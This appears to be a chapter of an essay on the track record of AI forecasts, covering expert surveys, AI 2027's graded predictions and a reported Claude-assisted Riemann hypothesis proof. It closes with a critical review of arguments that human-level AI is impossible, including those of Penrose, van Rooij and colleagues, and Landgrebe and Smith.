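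More recent sceptics have been proved wrong sooner. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, said we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about them. One of LEAP's experts cited the remark as a reason for doubt, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on the panel's second survey. Seventeen months after the remark, a mathematician working with an AI model proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Optimists' forecasts still fail too. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, another LEAP expert called a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would do 90% of American coding within six months, "a fantastic dud".

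Anecdotes like these can't show how well forecasters do in general, because people remember the most embarrassing predictions. Judging their overall record requires a systematic collection of predictions.

### The database of 257 predictions

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, of what was then the Singularity Institute, searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, as described earlier, and he and Sotala found little agreement among the dates. Experts commonly differed by fifty years, and seven predictions fell after 2100.

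Armstrong and Sotala tested the joke that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They found no sign of this in the 55 predictions for which they could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's estimated death.

The joke that AI is always about twenty years away has some support. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert (39%). The cynical explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make the work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will check the prediction during the forecaster's career.

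There are more innocent explanations. As in the earlier calculation, if human-level AI depends on a single missing idea, the expected wait doesn't shrink as time passes, and a sensible forecaster would keep saying "twenty years" until someone found it. Short forecasts are also more likely to be published, since "AI in 120 years" makes a less interesting article. AI Impacts guessed in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that this publication bias makes public statements less than a decade too optimistic, and that the tendency of optimists to become AI researchers adds around two decades.

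By 2012, 15 of the predictions had failed, and their predicted dates had been about as far off as those in the rest. Armstrong and Sotala found this uncanny, but it is less so on reflection, because a forecast made in 1970 could fail by 2012 only if its predicted date was less than 42 years away, so the failures had to come from the shorter forecasts. Nobody could compare the accuracy of different groups either, because human-level AI hadn't arrived, so every forecast whose date had passed was wrong, whichever group made it.

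### The misread column

The study's most striking claim was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. If AI researchers and journalists predict the same dates, the researchers' knowledge apparently isn't improving their predictions.

In 2016 Katja Grace explained on the AI Impacts blog that the claim came from a spreadsheet error. The published data had no column for who was an expert, but it did have columns for how each person had arrived at the prediction, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". The "expert authority" label was on 62 predictions, which was also the number of supposed experts, and the other 33 matched the number of supposed non-experts. Sotala thought the label must have been misread as showing who was an expert, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding was a mistake.

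A prediction seems to have been classed as "expert authority" if an expert gave a date without explaining it or if somebody else relied on experts. An AI researcher who supported a date with a model would therefore have counted as a non-expert, as happened to Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, who both work on AGI. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and three others were in both groups because they had given reasons for some predictions but not others, and this overlap would have made the two groups' predictions more alike.

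Grace saw only about ten entries that were obviously mislabelled, and she had doubts about thirty more. But the comparison was mostly between people who gave reasons and people who didn't, so readers could learn hardly anything about expertise from it.

Armstrong then redid the analysis with people sorted by occupation, using an edited version of the data:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
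|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect AI in 10 to 25 years, and half of the people outside all three fields thought it was more than 75 years away. Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

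The correction removes one argument for ignoring experts, but the database can't show whether their dates are any better than other people's. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to make a career of it, which could produce the table's gap between AGI researchers and everyone else even if neither group had any insight into the date.

### A survey of what 2025 would bring

Forecasters learn more from predictions they can check within a year. The AI Digest survey, whose 421 volunteers had a median date of 2030 for HLMI, also asked for specific forecasts for the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, describes the respondents as mostly junior: 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Epoch AI also gives a stricter definition of HLMI than the AI Futures Project's, quoted earlier. It covers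 every task and apparently includes robotics, which would make 2030 a bolder prediction.

The first questions were about scores on five tests of AI ability:

| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
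| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts, although the second column makes them look slightly better than they were. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% and the SWE-bench record to 71.7%. Based on figures from the AI Futures Project, about two-thirds of the ranked forecasters answered after that announcement. A rise to 40% on FrontierMath within a year is much easier to foresee from 24% than from 2%.

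Respondents' predictions were further off for Cybench than for any other test. Some seem to have reasoned that the test was hard without checking how fast scores had been rising. Others thought laboratories wouldn't want to advertise how well their models could hack.

Forecasts about the world outside the laboratories were less accurate. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning revenue at a combined rate of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025. The actual rate was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, and tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew nearly fivefold. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans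 to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of about 0.26, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anybody by, but the respondents clearly did worse here than at predicting test scores.

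The respondents were about right on benchmarks, but the AI Futures Project suggests it would be naive to conclude from this that HLMI is on track for 2030. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Because the two groups did about equally well, we can't use their 2025 predictions to tell which group is right about 2030.

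People with the same short-term forecast may disagree about what it implies. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI much later. Part of their disagreement is about how strongly a high benchmark score indicates that an AI could replace a worker. Both could predict next year's scores perfectly and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

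### How *AI 2027* has done

*AI 2027* is a detailed story about the near future that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI learns to do all of a leading company's coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Its writers included many specific predictions so that they could check them later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), also by the AI Futures Project, gives a pace for each measurable prediction, where 1 means that events kept up with the story and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

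Progress fell furthest short of the story's predictions in fixing software faults. The story predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests this skill, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. The company's value reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

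These graders were marking their own predictions, so some suspicion is reasonable, but they chose a method that lowered their score. They averaged across categories so that computing power, which they thought was less informative than what the models could do, would count for less. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, because seven were about computing power, which mostly grew as expected.

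However, some of the story's inputs are uncertain. The story depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the graders lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. As a result, their estimate for the end of the year was about the same as the story's starting value. Evidence about the speed-up conflicts. A randomised trial found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, but the median member of Anthropic's technical staff later estimated that AI had doubled their coding output.

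The graders judged that most of the story's descriptive predictions were on schedule, including AI agents that impressed people in demonstrations but bungled tasks in practice. The race between companies was a clear exception. In the story, the leading laboratory was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the graders put the real lead at two months at most.

If AI progresses at 65% of the pace in the story, and computing power and staff also grow more slowly, the takeoff that the story places in 2027 would run from about mid-2028 to mid-2030. That calculation assumes the story is wrong only about speed. A year of test scores and revenue can't confirm the step from automated coding to superintelligence, which critics find hardest to believe.

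In the story, the leading company earns $55 billion a year and is worth $2.5 trillion at the end of 2026. Anthropic went public in November in what Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* calls a trillion-dollar offering, so company values, at least, still seem to be behind the story's forecast.

### LEAP's experts and the speed of progress

LEAP's experts have tended to underestimate AI progress, whereas *AI 2027* overestimated it for 2025. In late 2025, the experts' median forecast for the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the score they had forecast for the end of 2030, within weeks of the survey closing.

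The jump was smaller than it sounds. As a commenter on the institute's article points out, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. But the experts knew what kind of test it was when they made their forecast, which was still far too low.

Something similar happened with a broader measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. When LEAP's spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the record for software tasks at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, with the survey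 still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, the record had passed the public's forecast and made more than four-fifths of the increase that the experts had expected by December.

The same experts gave even odds that AI would reach a time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters gave even odds of reaching it by 2028. Mythos's result is less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours, and the record had just doubled in one step, so these dates look late. However, time horizons get harder to measure as models improve, because testers need longer tasks.

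Together with the XPT's low forecasts for AI, this is decent evidence that experts as a group underestimate near-term progress on tests. The AI Digest volunteers, who expect human-level AI much sooner, came closer. This doesn't show that their date for AGI is more accurate, because the two groups answered different questions about different years, and the volunteers who expected AGI earlier didn't make better forecasts than the other volunteers.

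### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of unpredictable insight. They said only that such an old problem probably wouldn't be solved soon, and they thought any forecast would need very wide margins of error.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns the prime numbers, in 1859. He linked the primes to the zeta function, whose zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given size strays from a smooth estimate. He conjectured that all of the zeros have a real part of exactly ½, apart from the trivial zeros at the negative even numbers. This would keep the number of primes as close to the estimate as it could be.

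On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. In his announcement, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that he steered the work towards a promising setting but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

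The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Their joint statement, which ITHome's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in English, describes four checks. The formal statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, where specialists had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was the one in Mathlib. Several independent programs, some of which have been proved unable to accept a false argument, confirmed that the logic was valid.

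Hardly anybody predicted this, even shortly before it happened. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude, when asked to try the hypothesis, had failed to resolve it but had accidentally produced a lesser result. Scientific American reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the main problem was no closer to a solution. Terence Tao, probably the most admired living mathematician, suggested in October that people and AI might resolve it together by 2050, and until recently some forecasters had expected it to remain unresolved until 2035, according to Hindustan Times. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says the 2035 forecast was still current a week before the announcement.

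One strong hint had come on 6 October, when OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians regarded as a stepping stone. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see even that in his lifetime. He calls the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

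Armstrong and Sotala were therefore right that nobody could predict when the new idea would come. It came at least nine years earlier than the forecasters had thought, although people usually cite the unpredictability of new ideas as a reason to expect AGI late. A forecast with properly wide margins would have allowed for both an early arrival and a long delay.

### What LEAP had forecast

In a LEAP survey conducted between August and September 2025, experts estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. The median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more.

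The doubters stressed that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and that the problems needed deep new concepts. One expert wrote that current AI seemed unable to do this sort of creative mathematics "at all". The optimists pointed to AI's gold medals at the mathematical olympiad. They also cited Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half.

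Yet the proof hasn't settled LEAP's question. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains why in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The question counts a problem as solved only once the Clay Institute has recognised the solution, and the institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. Mayland noticed this and gave a 2% chance for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

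An expert who said 10% for 2027 will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, as if AI had failed to solve the problem in time. The scores for 2030 depend on when the institute recognises the proof. If it does so by then, the median expert's 20% will score 0.64 and Mayland's 40% will score 0.36. If it takes until 2031, they will score 0.04 and 0.16, and the more sceptical forecast will score better because of the institute's delay. A long delay is quite possible. The one earlier solution took more than seven years to be recognised, and Alpöge hasn't yet produced an explanation that people can read, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, hasn't decided whether he can award the prize at all, because the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

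The forecasters should be judged more by what they expected of AI than by the official score. Anyone who gave a 20% chance of recognition by 2030 was allowing for a solution published as late as 2028, so their probability for a proof by November 2026 must have been lower. The median expert was badly surprised, unless many experts had lowered their forecasts because of the rules. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035, though it had only 17 forecasters and required the AI to work independently, which Claude did not.

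Some bold predictions did well. In December 2025 the podcaster Alex Wissner-Gross predicted that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2026, probably the one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The futurist Thomas Frey gave this a 15% chance in *Assessing the Moonshots 2026 Predictions* (2025). Hassabis came close too. OpenAI announced a solution to Navier–Stokes in September 2026, about two months after his year and a half ran out, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one in November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Mathematicians have less confidence in OpenAI's solution than in the Riemann proof, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*.

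Mayland had given considerable weight to Hassabis's remark, after asking himself whether it was hype. That served him well, but it doesn't show that laboratory chiefs are reliable in general. Hassabis was speaking about the next 18 months and knew what his own researchers were working on. He doesn't have comparable knowledge of everything AGI would require.

### How far a milestone should move an AGI date

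Yudkowsky says a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the result people had most often named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything a computer can test conclusively, including improvements to AI itself. If he is right, AGI may be very close.

But mathematics may be unusually easy for AI. The number theorist Andrew Granville told Bulgarian television that mathematics has a clear goal that can be given to a computer, whereas nobody can specify exactly what makes a poem beautiful (BNT, *Изкуственият интелект овладя математиката*). *Understanding AI* raises the possibility of models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Simon and Newell's mistake is a reason to take this possibility seriously, since they too had watched a machine prove theorems and expected other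 abilities to follow.

Likelihood ratios can express the disagreement in numbers. Suppose Nora gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2032. She thinks AI had a 30% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis by now if AGI is that near, and a 10% chance if it isn't. Her ratio is 3, so the proof raises her odds from 1:3 to 1:1, or 50%. Omar also starts at 25% but agrees with Granville, and his two estimates are 30% and 25%. His ratio is 1.2, so he ends up at about 29%. Both accept that the proof is correct, but they disagree about how closely mathematics is tied to everything else, which the proof can't settle.

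Nora also shouldn't triple her odds again for each of the other two proofs, Navier–Stokes and quasi-Riemann. Like the four AI results in the XPT, the three proofs aren't independent, so her 50% already reflects most of the evidence.

The proof bears directly on an old argument that AGI will come late because it needs new ideas and only people have them. Tao had said in March that a proof of the hypothesis would almost certainly require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Keating's first impression was that the proof differs completely from the familiar ideas in OpenAI's quasi-Riemann result. If AI companies can now produce such insights with enough computing power, progress that depends on insight will start to look more like the product of steady effort and may become easier to forecast. So far they have managed this where a machine can check the answer,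 but nobody has shown that it works for whatever AGI still lacks.

Milestones that would distinguish Lifland's view from Erdil's, or Nora's from Omar's, have to come from work with unclear goals and no automatic check. Forecasters have few good measures of such work because it is harder to score. Revenue is a rough substitute, since customers pay for what they find useful. Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models are becoming more impressive at the rate expected by people who predict early dates, but more useful at the rate expected by people who predict late ones. The $30.4 billion in revenue in 2025 is evidence against his claim about usefulness, since it was nearly double the forecast of even a group that expected HLMI by 2030. But most of that revenue could have come from programmers, whose work a computer can often test, so it may not reflect progress on work with unclear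 goals.

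## Can an argument show that human-level AI will never come?

A sound proof that human-level AI is impossible would settle the question without forecasts. Readers could check the steps instead of deciding which experts to trust, and no new AI model could change the result.

Computer science does have proofs that something can never be done. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had such a program, called Checker. They could use it to write another program, Contrary, which reads a program's code and runs Checker to find out whether that program would stop if it were run on its own code. Contrary then runs forever if Checker outputs "stops", and stops if Checker outputs "runs forever". If we run Contrary on its own code, Checker's output is wrong either way, so Checker can't exist, however fast the chips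 or clever the programmers.

People often cite five arguments as if they did the same for human-level AI.

### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

J. R. Lucas's argument, described earlier, depends on a sentence G that amounts to "the formal system F cannot prove this sentence". A mathematician can supposedly see that G is true, while a machine that reasons by the rules of F can't prove it. Lucas concluded that the mathematician isn't that machine. Since F could be any consistent system that includes arithmetic, he also concluded that she isn't any machine.

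The physicist Roger Penrose developed this argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate, and he looked for it in quantum physics.

The mathematician can't see that G is true unless she knows that F is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including G. Without that knowledge, she can show only that if F is consistent, G is true, and F can prove that too. Gödel also showed that a consistent F can't prove its own consistency, which is the same thing the mathematician has to assume. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's article appeared.

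The argument works only if F describes the mathematician's own reasoning and she knows that this reasoning is consistent. But people often believe contradictory things. Lucas replied that these are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent formal system would prove anything, even that 1 = 2. Penrose considered only what mathematicians accept after careful checking, but careful checking can fail. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from principles that seemed obviously true, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. Even if our best mathematical reasoning is consistent, it may follow rules too complicated for anyone to write down, in which case nobody could construct the sentence G for it.

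The argument also has little to do with most intellectual work. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. This limit doesn't make him less intelligent than other people, and a machine with a similar limit could still be excellent at tax law.

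Penrose's argument, if sound, would show only that human-level AI is impossible in principle on ordinary computers. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2026) points out that Penrose allows human thought to be a computation of some other kind. If so, engineers might one day build a machine that uses the same physics as the brain.

### A proof that learning human behavior is intractable

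The most ambitious recent attempt comes from the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024). They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about how people behave and can use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. They ask whether Dr. Ingenia could find it in a realistic amount of time.

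They call her task AI-by-Learning. A situation s is a string of n zeros and ones, and a behavior b is another such string. Dr. Ingenia can draw examples (s, b) from a distribution D, which describes what people do in each situation. Out of the set B of all possible behaviors, only those in a smaller set B_s are human-like in situation s. She has room to store a program of length K. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

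Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Random guessing succeeds at a rate of |B_s|/|B|. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviors are human-like, that rate is 5%. The margin over guessing, ε(n), can be small, and it can shrink as situations get longer, though no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. In this example, a program that acts like a person 6% of the time might be good enough. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program on every attempt, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

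To show that even this is too hard, van Rooij and colleagues use a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and must say which of two cases holds, with a promise that one of them does. Either an efficient program of length k or less predicts every label, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin flip. Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this puzzle is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows such a method for any NP-hard problem.

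The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose some method M makes AI-by-Learning tractable.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviors, and set K equal to k.
3. Run M many times, test each program it produces on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If that program does noticeably better than a coin flip, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
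5. M would therefore make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable too. Since that puzzle is intractable, M can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that building a human-like mind this way is "possible in principle but provably infeasible".

### Guerzhoy's objection

In step 1, M is a method for learning human behavior, but step 2 uses it on a puzzle that may have nothing to do with human behavior. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies this as the central flaw. M could be very good at learning what people do and useless at arbitrary puzzles, in which case step 4 would give wrong answers and there would be no contradiction. The proof works only if M can learn from every distribution that a computer can sample quickly. It therefore shows that no practical method can learn everything, which computer scientists already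 believed in the 1980s.

Guerzhoy shows that every step of the proof stays the same if "human behavior" is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. If the proof were sound, it would therefore also show that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, but machines have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

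Photographs are learnable because they have structure, and engineers can choose methods that suit it. Human behavior has structure too. Chess players make legal moves, and people who answer a question mostly use real words. To repair the proof, someone would have to define the distribution of human behavior mathematically and then show that this particular distribution is hard to learn.

Defenders of the proof could reply that human behavior is almost arbitrary after all. Van Rooij and colleagues note that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. Some people encrypt messages by hand, and nobody can learn to predict the output of a good cipher without the key. Guerzhoy answers that if the data include the person's intermediate steps, the learning may become much easier. If the data leave out both the steps and the key, the task may be impossible, but it is no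 longer interesting, because other people can't predict the encrypted message either and a machine doesn't need to do so to match them.

Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that existing AI systems don't meet even the low standard in their theorem. This is hard to believe, because if the possible behaviors are strings of text, nearly all of them are gibberish, and a chatbot that answers in relevant English does far better than random guessing. They write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. That may be good advice, but a system only has to do slightly better than chance to meet the theorem's standard.

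Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn to match people. He leaves the question where it was before the proof.

### Does the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis matter?

The proof also depends on an unproven assumption. Hirahara's theorem shows only that if Perfect-vs-Chance had a fast solution, programs that use random numbers could quickly solve every problem in the class NP. Most computer scientists think that's impossible. Their belief is slightly stronger than the more famous conjecture that P ≠ NP, and Guerzhoy points out that nobody has proved either.

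In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) called the week's big news on their computer science blog. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver has to set n variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, with at most three variables in each condition. If P ≠ NP, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows faster than any fixed power of n. The Exponential Time Hypothesis went further and said that it grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. According to the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), the new method takes roughly

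exp(n/√log n)

steps. Because √log n keeps growing, though very slowly, this eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any fixed c. But it is still enormous. Taken literally, the formula gives about 10^165 steps for 1,000 variables, whereas a method that took n³ steps would need only a billion.

So 3-SAT may still be intractable, and P versus NP remains open. The refutation doesn't affect the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, because Hirahara's theorem is about NP-hardness and doesn't rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Some related results did rely on it. Hirahara mentions that Rahul Ilango had shown that a problem about finding the smallest formula for a function is hard if the hypothesis is true. Now that the hypothesis has been refuted, Ilango's result no longer gives a reason to think the problem is hard.

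The refutation is still a reason to be careful with the word "intractable". Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up to situations of human complexity would consume an "astronomical" amount of resources. NP-hardness alone doesn't imply this, because it doesn't establish how fast the required resources grow or how large they are at any particular problem size.

The length limit K poses a further difficulty. Hirahara notes that in the puzzles behind his theorem, it is easy to find some program that fits the examples, using the method schoolchildren learn for solving simultaneous equations. It is hard to decide whether a much shorter program would also work. An engineer with enough memory for the longer program could therefore use it without answering that question. Whether learning stays NP-hard without a tight limit on length is an open problem, although there is evidence from cryptography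 that some things would be hard to learn anyway.

### What the proof would establish

If the proof were sound, it would show that human-level AI is impossible in practice, at least for engineers who rely on examples of human behavior. Van Rooij and colleagues use it mainly to argue against the claim that AGI is inevitable, and when they mention dates, they refer to the next few decades. Their public statements go further. In ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*, van Rooij calls AGI "impossible", and her co-author Olivia Guest says there will never be enough computing power to create it with machine learning.

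The existence of human beings is some evidence against such a sweeping claim. Guerzhoy argues that if no feasible physical process can produce creatures with human-level language, then our own existence is either an astronomically lucky accident or a sign that P = NP. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their theorem doesn't cover evolution, which didn't work by copying examples of human behavior. In that case, the theorem also doesn't cover engineers who learn from trial and error, as evolution did.

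### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach "never" from the nature of the brain. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they compare building AGI to building a perpetual motion machine. The computer scientist Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument in detail. Its core is:

1. The human brain is a complex system, whose parts constantly affect one another and its surroundings.
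2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behavior, and no such model of a complex system is possible.
4. Human-level AI is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, now support step 3 with the idea of ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, the money grows by 5% a round. But a win followed by a loss multiplies a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, after 100 rounds the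 average is about $13,000, because a few very lucky players have nearly all the money, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents.

Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning has a similar problem. A model's error on past examples is a good estimate of its future error only if future cases come from the same distribution. They argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing new kinds of situations, so a model that did very well on past examples may still fail on future ones.

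Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee, but a machine can work well without one, as people do. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. In that case, non-ergodicity alone can't show that a system is impossible to model, and they need another reason.

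Landgrebe and Smith also say that the human brain responds well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this ability is what intelligence is. As materialists, they accept that the brain does this by physical means. But they argue that a machine couldn't do the same because nobody could obtain the necessary model. Simulating a brain from the laws of physics would require the starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles, as well as the brain's surroundings. This is a good reply to the argument that computers will one day simulate a brain because they can simulate physics. However, they accept that a simulation may be possible in principle, so their argument is about what people can achieve in practice.

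### Rapaport's reply

Rapaport had already argued in 2023 that Landgrebe and Smith show at most a practical impossibility. He questions whether AGI requires emulating the brain. A machine could produce the same results in a different way, and it would only have to fall somewhere within the range of human ability. Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport asks why the cars must be perfect, when having fewer serious accidents than human drivers would be enough. He adds that people get by with incomplete models of the world, and that a complete one might even be a hindrance, because anyone who paid attention to everything would be unable to act.

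Rapaport then separates two meanings of "cannot" in step 3: that no known mathematics can model complex systems, and that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith offer evidence for the weaker claim but need the stronger one. Proving it would take a proof like Turing's, which they don't have. To rule out a revolution in mathematics, they cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, so readers must still rely on expert opinion. He compares the whole argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

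In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith don't answer Rapaport by name, but they add that much of human intelligence is practical and unconscious, and that nobody could ever supply training data for it. Peter Denning makes a similar argument from tacit knowledge. But a machine can sometimes learn a skill from examples even though no one can put the skill into words. A person who can't explain how she recognises a friend's face can still label photographs of him, and programs have learned to recognise faces from labelled photographs. Researchers will have to find out by experiment how far such learning extends to violin playing or nursing.

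Landgrebe and Smith make one prediction that is easier to check. They expect tests with constantly renewed problems to show that machines can't cope with material missing from their training data. Six weeks after the date on their paper, Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was certainly missing from the training data. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics follows explicit rules and isn't a complex system in their sense. That reply would fit their theory, but they would have to narrow the prediction.

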